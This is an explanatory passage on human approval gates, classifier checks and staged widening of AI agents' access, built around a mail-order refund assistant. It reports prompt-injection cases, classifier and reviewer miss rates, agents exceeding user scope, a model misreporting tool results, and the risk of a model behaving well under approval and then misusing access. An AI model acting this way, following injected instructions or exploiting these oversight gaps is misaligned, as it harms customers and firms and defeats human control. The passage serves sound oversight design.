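For approval to work, the person approving a request has to notice when it differs from earlier ones, understand what it would do, have time to check it, and be able to stop it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a checkpoint after a payment or message has been sent "records consent too late". Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents it examined, 40 clearly described how the agent reaches its tools, but only 6 made clear where the checkpoints are. Developers may have controls that they don't publish, but a buyer who relies on such documents often can't tell whether approval comes before the agent acts.

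Many approval prompts don't give people enough information to understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run.

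In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much improving prompts helps. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the reviewer can't tell that anything is wrong without knowing where the file's contents came from.

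Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four kinds of prompt. Half the requests were malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
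| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The effect of rearranging the facts is uncertain. After adjustment, it could range from about 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the malicious requests. These people were volunteers, and half the requests they saw were malicious, so an employee who sees one malicious request a month has less reason to look closely than they did.

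For the tablecloth, a good approval prompt would show the £98, the £38 price of the order, the customer's photograph and any earlier claims. The harness should take these facts from the firm's records, because if the assistant writes the summary, the employee judges the assistant's account of the case. The harness must also run exactly the call she approved, and request approval again if the amount changes.

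### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

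Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users who had had about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between the user's message and its next stop. The two trends are compatible because someone who approves every step can reject the next one, while someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt.

A rough calculation suggests that this switch isn't the whole explanation. Let *a* be the interruption rate in automatic sessions and *m* the rate in manual ones, and assume that neither changes with experience and that both kinds of session have equally many turns. Then

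0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5% and 0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9%,

which gives *a* = 21% and *m* = 1%. So large a gap is possible, but it seems more likely that experienced users also interrupt more within each kind of session. Anthropic suggests that they may have a better sense of when to step in, or may attempt harder tasks that need more input. Those who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start.

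More interruptions don't necessarily prevent more harm. People interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls made by agents that customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude classified the calls from limited context, and manual checks showed that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

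If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a person who approves each of them will see one prompt for every 125 calls. That rate may not hold in other fields, because almost half of these calls came from software engineering, where developers can often restore an earlier version. In the mail-order assistant's refund run, two of the four calls are hard to undo, so its supervisor needs a narrower rule than approving every irreversible action.

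### One dangerous command

People who have to approve many mostly harmless actions pay less attention over time, which engineers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This is stronger evidence that users were tired of prompts than the 97% of permission prompts they approve, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one in a thousand were dangerous. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, but this doesn't show that they would catch more dangers in plans, since people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

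To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. An automatic classifier that allows or blocks each action stopped 937 (89%) of the same commands.

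Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked 6 commands that the classifier allowed. The rest of this table follows from those numbers.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

A second check is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. Here, people caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Adding a person behind the classifier would have raised the total number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

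The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

### How far to trust the comparison

The testers had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and a deleted database would not have affected them. A developer responsible for her own company's data would probably catch more than 13.6%. The low stakes cast more doubt on that figure than on the decline within sessions, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start.

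Anthropic sells the product and benefits when customers let it run for longer. The commands were clearly dangerous, which favors a classifier that has a written list of dangerous kinds of action. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's evidence on false alarms comes from a different test.

Two further results support auto mode, where the classifier decides, less strongly than they appear to. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, a model graded the harm, and rates among flagged sessions don't show how common harm is overall. In an outside test of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three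 Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so the models resisted nearly every attack without the classifier's help. Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an independent laboratory study, also found that people miss a lot. Its 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the fault caused an automatic check to fail, participants readily noticed it. When the code passed the check, they found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 tasks, even though the instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. In 79% of the tasks where they didn't find and fix the fault, they rated their confidence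 at 4 or 5 out of 5. A firm therefore can't identify its weak reviewers by asking them how confident they are.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. Skill in the programming language helped, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

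This is a problem for firms that move staff from doing the work to approving it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing wears down the abilities it requires. The mail-order firm could have each approver handle some complaints from start to finish, so that she can still recognize a false claim.

### Approval by classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering report, describes how the classifier works. Read-only tools run without a check, and so do edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can review those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which in March was a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6.

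The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. The second runs only if the first flags the action, and it reasons in writing about the same material. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the tools' results. This keeps the agent's arguments for a bad action, and hostile text from web pages, out of the classifier's input. However, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", for example, the classifier can't determine whose job it is.

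In the March tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

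When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the harness escalates to a person, or ends the run if nobody is available. These limits catch an agent that keeps attempting actions the classifier flags as dangerous, but an action the classifier wrongly allows runs without human review. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

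#### Rules that nobody wrote down

Outside tests on vaguer requests gave much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks that deliberately left open which objects it could change. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. Over a third of the changes never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing project files. The classifier missed 70% of the bad actions that did reach it and blocked 32% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues note that their tasks differ from ordinary use, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

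In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks with newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The automatic checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. The checkers didn't block out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

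Yang and colleagues tested nine language models as checkers under a common procedure, and each missed between 29% and 87% of the bad actions. The main cause was missing information. In 132 of 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' results. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that colleagues' files are off limits. A checker built on a language model may also share the blind spots of the model it checks, but that explains little of this result.

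When the researchers added the rule to the request, the three products' miss rates on recorded actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the products blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Stating the rules at the start therefore worked better than checking actions afterwards. However, these rules were complete because the researchers took them from the benchmark's answers, and a real user may forget one.

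A checker needs the relevant facts as well as the rules. Even when given the rules, the nine models missed 60% of wrongly cancelled jobs, because the command contained only a job's number. Adding the tools' results cut this to 4%, but would also expose a checker to any hostile text in them. A firm can avoid part of this risk by having the harness supply only a few facts from trusted records, such as the job's owner.

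A checker can also work without a language model. Hossain and colleagues built one that records which files each new file came from and compares the result with the user's limits. In 120 attacks on one agent, it cut the number that succeeded from 52 to 6, while the number of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 104 to 100. Persuasive text can't mislead this checker as it can a language model, but the checker needs complete records. When the researchers withheld some records, it detected only 64% of violations that depended on earlier steps.

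### Which actions should go to a person

Whether it is worth asking an employee depends on how likely she is to catch a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a request is wrong, *h* the probability that she notices, *L* the loss she would prevent and *k* the cost of her time. Asking her pays for itself if

*p h L* > *k*.

If 2% of the ordinary £38 refunds are wrong, the reviewer has to catch at least 16% or 17% of those to cover the cost of her time, which is about 13p for a half-minute check at £15 an hour. Anthropic's testers, who were reviewing shell commands, caught about 17% of the bad ones early in a session and 5% after fifty prompts. Results for refunds may differ, but at those rates she would break even in the first hour and lose the firm money for the rest of the day.

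The calculation is different for refunds above the order price. Suppose there are ten a day, and a fifth of them are unjustified and would lose the firm £60 each. If she spends two minutes on each request and catches half the bad ones, her time costs 50p per request and prevents an average loss of £6. She is also more likely to catch the bad ones because she sees only ten requests. Every harmless prompt that the firm adds to her queue takes up her time and also lowers *h* for the others.

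Her judgement is most useful when a decision depends on something that isn't in any rule or record, such as whether a loyal customer deserves an exception. Ordinary code compares an amount with a price more reliably than she does. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes that the harness first block actions that are never allowed, then pass low-risk ones, and send only the rest to a person. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds that payments, deletions, credentials, permission changes and outside messages need not all be supervised in the same way, but somebody should choose how each is supervised. For the mail-order firm, the result might look like this.

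| Action | Supervision |
|---|---|
| Look up the customer's own order | None beforehand; the harness keeps a record |
| First refund, up to the order's price | A rule in the harness; staff review a sample |
| Routine apology to the address on the order | A short delay in the outbox; staff review a sample |
| Refund above the price, or a second claim | An employee approves before payment |
| Email that accuses a customer of fraud | An employee reads and sends it |
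| Delete order records | Always blocked for the assistant |

A classifier can shorten the queue further. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous and the classifier performs as it did in Anthropic's March tests. Out of 100,000 actions, it would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. Five in six blocked actions would be harmless, but an employee could review fewer than 500 actions instead of 100,000. If the classifier blocked a third of harmless actions, as in the deliberately vague tasks, the employee would have more than 30,000 to review.

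As Anthropic did, the firm can measure *h* by occasionally inserting a false request that the harness will not carry out. If approvers miss most of these requests, the firm should shorten the queue or improve the prompt before relying on the approvers.

### Who decides what needs approval

Someone has to draw up such a table, and the agent is a poor choice. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a language model judges whether each proposed action is irreversible or harmful enough to need approval, and is instructed to ask when unsure. This handles actions nobody foresaw, but a model that underestimates an action's consequences won't request approval for it. Feng and colleagues describe an approver who, before the agent starts, names the actions that need her consent.

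Users don't necessarily write good rules, though. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that the users wrote stopped less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. Yang and colleagues got large gains from complete rules, so the two results together suggest that rules work well but are hard to write. The firm can first test its rules on a few hundred old complaints to see which payments they would have let through.

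The harness also shouldn't create rules from repeated approvals. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a preference. If an employee has allowed thirty large refunds in a row, the harness shouldn't conclude that she wants to allow them all. The researchers also recommend letting people reject a whole approach, not just a single action. Otherwise, if she rejects the £98 refund, the assistant might look for an old order to refund the extra £60 against.

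Whoever would be responsible for a loss should set the rules. For a programming agent on a developer's own computer, that is mostly the developer, although her employer may forbid some actions. At the mail-order firm, it is the manager responsible for refunds. When an action affects outsiders, such as the gym member who lost a place on the waiting list, the service has to check the user's authority as well as the user's consent.

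The harness also has to choose an approver for each request. A developer can reasonably approve her own requests, since she bears most of the consequences. But if a warehouse temp requests a refund on his sister's order, the approval prompt has to go to someone else.

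## Widening access in stages

Staged integration means giving a model tools, permissions and independence step by step, with each step depending on evidence from the one before. At the mail-order firm, for example, an employee might approve every refund the assistant proposes in March and only the larger ones in June, if the refunds in between go well.

At each stage, the firm decides which tools and permissions the assistant has, what people do while it works, what evidence the firm needs before widening access, and which events will lead the firm to restrict access again. Firms easily forget to specify these events. If a firm removes an approval gate without doing so, it has no agreed reason to bring the gate back.

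### Staged release and gradual rollout

Staged release controls who can get a model. In 2019 OpenAI published the parameters of its language model GPT-2 over nine months, starting with less powerful versions, and used the time to look for problems. Companies now use the term more loosely for any launch that starts with a few users, as OpenAI's plugins did. A cautious release can still give every user broad integration immediately. For example, a thousand early users could each receive an assistant with full control of their email.

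In a gradual rollout, a common software practice, engineers release a new version of a program to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and withdraw it if errors rise. The number of users grows, but the program's rights stay the same. This works well for faults that show up quickly, such as crashes, but a firm may not hear about a misdirected refund for weeks. Gradual rollout is easy to combine with widening a program's rights in stages. When the mail-order firm first lets the assistant pay refunds on its own, it could do so for 5% of complaints.

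### What the security agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommended staged integration, which they called "progressive deployment", in their May 2026 guidance. An organisation should first restrict an agent's actions with limited APIs or a sandbox, then widen its access and autonomy in phases. It should evaluate the agent continuously and use the results to decide when to expand or withdraw access.

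In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker who compromises a minor tool then inherits the power to change contracts and approve payments.

The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and that an agent approved for such tasks must not be able to move on to riskier ones by itself. Taken literally, this might rule out even the mail-order assistant, which handles customers' home addresses. Until security practices mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The mail-order firm would then pay refunds in a daily batch that staff can still cancel, even if customers prefer instant payment.

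In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to start with lower-risk uses and give agents more autonomy only as assurance improves. The incident is weak evidence for that advice, because it happened in a test of the models' maximum hacking ability with the usual safeguards off. It shows what capable agents can do, but not whether introducing them in stages would prevent such a break-in. The advice also doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to move up a stage.

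### Ladders and promotion rules

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a common format for recording work that people and agents share. It defines three modes for an agent. In shadow mode, the software records the agent's output but doesn't deliver it. In trial mode, it can deliver the output, but a person reviews every result. In production mode, the organisation's policy determines which results need review.

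Shahid and colleagues give an example of a promotion rule that requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents or policy violations, limits on how often people reject or change the agent's work, and a person's approval. The share of tasks that the agent declines to decide must also fall within an expected range, because an agent that declines too often is of little use and one that hardly ever declines may be guessing. Each organisation sets its own thresholds.

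Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, promote each skill separately, so an assistant could write apologies alone while a person still approves its refunds. A skill has four tiers. The agent first only observes, then writes drafts in isolation, then produces work that a person approves before it takes effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The first promotion needs an observation period and a person's authorisation. For later ones, the software divides the agent's outputs into consecutive windows and calculates ρ(*W*), the share of outputs in window *W* that a person had to correct. It promotes the skill if and only if

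ρ(*W*ₜ) < ρ(*W*ₜ₋₃) ∧ ρ(*W*ₜ) ≤ τ ∧ *Q* ∧ *H*.

People must have corrected the agent less often than they did three windows earlier, and no more often than a fixed limit τ. *Q* means that enough outputs pass an automatic quality score, if the organisation has a reliable one. *H* means that a person has authorised the promotion on the record. The software lowers the tier automatically, without authorisation, when corrections exceed a limit or the inputs become too unfamiliar.

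The requirement for improvement is a weak point. An assistant that never needed a correction would fail it, because its count of corrections couldn't fall any further. A mediocre assistant can also pass by luck. If people correct a steady 4% of outputs and each window holds 50 outputs, the later window will contain fewer corrections than the earlier one about 40% of the time. The fixed limit is therefore more useful. Weber and Taneja's pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, measured output quality and didn't test the promotion rule.

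Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, review agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They write each level *k* of autonomy as a contract,

*C*ₖ = (*T*ₖ, *R*ₖ, *G*ₖ, *U*ₖ, *B*ₖ),

which lists the permitted tools, the evidence the agent must collect before it acts, the checks it can't bypass, the duties for rollout, rollback and record-keeping, and the budgets for cost, time and risk. On the lowest of four rungs, a copilot searches and summarises. An analyst diagnoses faults with tools that mostly read. A planner-executor can make approved kinds of change, each with a rollback plan, and a closed-loop controller acts continuously within a narrow range.

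These contracts state what must hold at each level, but not how long an agent must perform well before it moves to the next. Bilal and colleagues offer them as a template that nobody has validated at every level. In the research they reviewed, the evidence was comparatively strong for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete for agents that change configurations.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time. Hundreds of clean restarts of a service are not evidence that the same agent can safely replace passwords, because a bad replacement could lock the operators out. Each class therefore has its own record. Irreversible or far-reaching actions always require approval, however good the record becomes, and some failures are so rare that an organisation could never gather enough cases to justify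 removing the approver.

The proposals differ most in what they promote. CHAP's example promotes a version of an agent, Weber and Taneja promote a skill, and Jarmak promotes a class of action. For the mail-order firm, the class of action is the safest unit, because "handling complaints" as a single skill would cover both a £6 refund and a £600 one. Whichever unit it uses, the firm should record the current level of autonomy. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) suggests keeping this record in versioned documents, so that the team decides on changes in autonomy instead of leaving them to one employee's habit.

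### Four stages for the mail-order assistant

The next table applies these ideas to a firm with 500 complaints a day, 150 of which lead to a refund of £20 or less. The thresholds are only illustrative.

| Stage | Tools and rights | People's role | Evidence needed to advance | Reasons to step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Reads orders; the harness records proposed emails and refunds | Staff handle every complaint as before | Under 5% of proposals wrong in 5,000 complaints | The assistant tries to read another customer's order |
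| Drafts only | Also saves drafts | Staff edit and send each email, and pay refunds themselves | Staff correct a fact in under 5% of 2,000 drafts | A draft contains another customer's details |
| Refunds with approval | Also requests refunds, up to the order's price | An employee approves each refund | A second employee finds no mistake in a set batch of 600 small refunds | The firm pays a refund on the wrong order |
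| Small refunds alone | Pays the first refund on an order, up to £20, with a limit of £3,000 a day | Staff approve larger refunds and check a sample of small ones | No further stage planned | Two wrong refunds in a week's sample; a new model, prompt or tool |

Shadow mode takes ten working days. Suppose the assistant proposes the same action the staff took in 4,600 of the 5,000 complaints. A senior employee examines the other 400 and finds that both answers were acceptable in 240, the staff were wrong in 60 and the assistant was wrong in 100. The assistant therefore agrees with the staff 92% of the time and has a known error rate of 2%. The assistant and the staff may also have made the same mistake, so she checks 200 of the matching cases and finds two errors. That suggests about 46 errors among all 4,600, which brings the assistant's error rate to roughly 3%. The estimate is rough, but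 in the next stage the assistant only writes drafts.

Shadow mode shows little beyond the assistant's first step. The customer receives and answers the employee's email, so the firm can't see what would have followed the assistant's. Simulations that continue old conversations have the same limitation. The drafts stage reduces it, because staff send many of the assistant's emails and the assistant then has to handle the replies.

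In the drafts stage, the harness still has no payment key, so a wrong proposal can cost money only if an employee acts on it. The harness gets the key in the third stage, when the rule on order number and price also takes effect. In the fourth stage, the employee no longer sees small refunds before the assistant issues them, but the rule still applies, and the daily limit stops the assistant after £3,000 in refunds.

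### When 98% approval misleads

Suppose that the assistant requests 1,000 refunds in a month when staff must approve each one. Staff approve 850 as they stand, change 130 before approving them, and reject 20. Jarmak separates three rates, each a share of all the proposals reviewed: proposals approved, proposals approved without changes, and proposals changed. Here the approval rate is 98%, but the unmodified approval rate is 85%.

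The changes matter because no one would make them if the assistant acted alone. If 120 of them only reword the reason for the refund, those are harmless. If the other 10 correct the amount or the order number, the assistant would have made at least 30 wrong payments on its own, counting the 20 rejected requests. A firm that records only executed refunds would miss both the changes and the rejections.

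Staff also approve some bad requests. Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting test cases. Suppose the harness inserts 40 false requests and staff stop 24 of them, or 60%. If staff catch real mistakes at the same rate, the 30 they caught imply a total of about 50, of which 20 got through. The assistant's real error rate would then be around 5%, although the approval rate suggested 2%. With only 40 planted requests, this estimate is rough, and the total could be anywhere from about 40 to 70.

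No good evidence supports any particular approval rate as a threshold for widening access. Jarmak traces the common suggestion of 95% unmodified approvals to a practitioner's article that reports no measurements to support it.

### How long a record has to be

A count of clean approvals can be just as arbitrary, as *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) concedes about a rule that relaxed scrutiny after ten. At 95% confidence, ten clean runs rule out only failure rates above 26%. Ruling out rates above 0.5% takes 598 clean runs by the exact form of the rule of three, so the table uses a batch of 600, which takes four days at 150 small refunds a day. The second employee is there because approvers who miss two in five mistakes could easily produce a record that only looks clean.

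Some schemes reset the count to zero after a failure. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% would then need about 820 approvals on average to reach 598 in a row, and one at 0.5% would need about 3,800. The second assistant will therefore also pass eventually if the firm keeps waiting. The 95% confidence holds only for a batch fixed in advance, so the firm should limit the number of attempts and keep records of the failed batches.

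Even if a batch shows no errors, up to 49 of the roughly 9,750 small refunds in a quarter could be wrong, though the £20 limit on each refund would keep the total loss below £1,000.

Aircraft certification has a similar problem, because test flights can't show that a type will fly safely for decades. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes that regulators at first need confidence only that a small fleet will fly safely for, say, six months. Six months of safe flights then support a prediction about a larger fleet over the next six. Researchers have since applied the idea to self-driving cars as "confidence bootstrapping", according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

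A simple calculation shows how far each record stretches. If a firm starts out regarding every failure rate as equally likely and then sees *n* clean cases, the probability that the next *m* are also clean is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After 600 clean refunds, there is a 91% chance that the next 60 will all be clean, but only a 50% chance that the next 600 will be. A good record therefore supports a prediction over a much shorter period than the record covers. The firm could let the assistant work alone for half a day, then check every refund, and lengthen the interval as the record grows.

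### A support centre that went through the stages

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case that closely resembles the mail-order assistant. The company T-Tech first logged how its support operators worked, usually for at least a week, and trained a small language model to predict their next action. The model then worked as a copilot that could carry out harmless steps, such as opening a form, while operators accepted or corrected each critical action, such as sending a message or closing a chat.

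These corrections came from situations that the model itself had reached, which is the kind of training data DAgger collects. The company also used them to train a second model, the critic, to estimate whether an action is correct. In the next stage, the software carried out critical actions when the critic's score was high enough, but an operator still confirmed the end of each session. In the last stage, the software could finish sessions alone. If measurements worsen for one kind of issue, the software switches that kind back to copilot mode.

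Operators accepted 91.7% of proposed transfers to another department or person but only 50.8% of proposed messages, which supports Jarmak's advice to keep separate records. Rejection was also a poor measure of error. The researchers estimated from samples of the 9,370 rejected actions that 37.2% of rejections reflected an operator's preference or an optional step. The mail-order firm should therefore record why staff change a draft as well as how often.

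In randomised comparisons with about 15,000 customers per group, the full system finished 45% of sessions without an operator and cut operators' active time per customer by 39%, from 227 to 139 seconds. Removing the mandatory final confirmation cut active time from 188 to 150 seconds, a 20% reduction, though the paper reports it as 25%. Operators who graded the results without knowing their origin found no significant difference in quality.

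Average quality can stay the same while a few customers suffer serious mistakes. The company set the critic's threshold so that operators would accept, for example, at least 90% of the critical actions it let through, which means they could have rejected up to 10%. That rate may be tolerable for the wording of a message, but it would be far too high for refunds.

### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (August 2025) announced the first stage of a larger launch, an extension that let Claude click, type and fill in forms in a user's browser. The company started with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan and asked for people without safety-critical or sensitive set-ups. It blocked high-risk categories of website, including financial services. Claude asked for confirmation before actions such as publishing or buying, though less often in an experimental autonomous mode.

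Anthropic had tested the agent in that mode with 123 prompt injection cases from 29 scenarios. The new protections lowered the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, where it stood when the pilot began. In one attack, which the new protections later stopped, an email posing as a message from the user's employer got Claude to delete the user's mail. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) credited the company with devoting most of its announcement to security. Two days earlier, he had written that he expected the whole idea of such extensions to be "fatally flawed".

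On 24 November, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. By then it was using a stronger test, in which an automated attacker could try 100 times in each environment. Anthropic reported that attacks on its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards and 7.6% with the old ones. It added that even 1% was a meaningful risk. On 18 December it extended access to its other paid plans.

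In 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced a change in the human role as well, with a classifier now approving actions automatically unless the user switches this off. The company also retired an earlier test because its attacks no longer succeeded against the newest models. A harder replacement used attacks from professional red-teamers. With all safeguards on, none succeeded against three of the newer models, and 0.3% succeeded against a fourth, Claude Fable 5.

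On that harder test, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the 1.4% failure rate that had supported the wider launch clearly depended on the attacks Anthropic knew about then. A firm should therefore update its hostile tests before each stage.

This launch combined staged release, as the audience grew in three steps, with staged integration, as Claude later needed fewer approvals. The announcements don't give a threshold that Anthropic set in advance for either change. They report attack rates from tests but not how often something went wrong for the 1,000 pilot users, although the pilot's stated purpose was to learn from real use.

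### Records that no longer apply

A weakness of widening access in stages is that the early cases are the easy ones. The firm starts with small refunds because little can go wrong, but a fraudster has more reason to write a clever complaint about a £600 dinner service. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) analyses the equivalent problem for self-driving cars. Cautious assessors may need a long record from a second city even after 69 million miles without a death in the first, and with 80% confidence that the second is safer. Driving in the first city can't remove the remaining doubt about whether the second is safer, and in the worst case it makes that doubt more important.

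Larger refunds therefore need their own record, starting again with approval. The small refunds test the payment connection and the order rule, which both kinds share, but they provide little evidence of how well the assistant judges an expensive claim.

When the model changes, the existing record may no longer apply to any class of action. Jarmak notes that a record describes one combination of model, prompts and harness, and that changing any of them reopens the question. An upgrade can make a model less reliable. GPT-5.4, for example, misreported tool results more often than GPT-5.2 had. *Soei* (2026) proposes automatic demotion when repeated tests or live results cross a threshold, and gives a model upgrade as an example.

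Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, goes further and ties an agent's authority to evidence that is still valid and fits current conditions. If a trading agent passed its tests in a calm market, a crash can reduce its limits even though the agent has not changed. Orders it queued under the old limits must then pass a fresh check. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker, but the mail-order firm could apply the same principle before Christmas, when its complaints and customers are different.

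If the four stages take eight weeks and the supplier replaces the model every six months, a firm that starts again each time would spend nearly a third of its time requalifying the assistant. It can reduce that time by staying on one version for as long as the supplier allows. When it switches, it can run the new model on the 5,000 recorded complaints overnight and go back to approving refunds for a few days. That is a reasonable compromise for £20 refunds, because the rule and the daily limit still apply if the shortened test misses something.

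### Behaviour after the approver leaves

An assistant may also treat the approval stage as a test and act differently once its refunds no longer need approval. If the refund tool returns "awaiting approval" in one stage and "paid" in the next, the model can easily tell the stages apart. If refunds are processed in daily batches, the harness can truthfully return "queued" in both stages.

Random checks help too, as long as the model can't predict which refunds staff will examine. If 10% of small refunds started to go wrong, a daily sample of 15 would have about a 79% chance of including at least one of them. But sampling offers little protection against a model that behaves well a thousand times and then misuses its access once. Staged integration can't rule that out either, because every earlier stage would look perfect, so the firm can only limit how much one such action could cost.

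Once customers learn that the firm pays claims under £20 without human review, more of them will make false claims just below that limit, such as £19 for a teapot that isn't broken. The record from the approval stage doesn't include these customers. The firm should therefore treat a jump in claims just below the limit as a reason to return to an earlier stage, even if the assistant follows every rule.

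### What slow stages cost

If the assistant would save £300 a day working alone, an eight-week staged rollout could cost the firm £12,000 in lost savings. The actual cost is lower because the assistant starts saving time once it writes drafts. T-Tech's copilot system reduced operators' time by 16% compared with a chatbot and scripted steps, and the company says it can start selectively automating a new procedure within about two weeks.

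Stages that are too slow can also defeat their purpose, because a manager who faces months of approvals for £6 refunds may hand over the whole payment key. The firm can avoid this by matching the length of each stage, and of the tests before it, to the possible loss.

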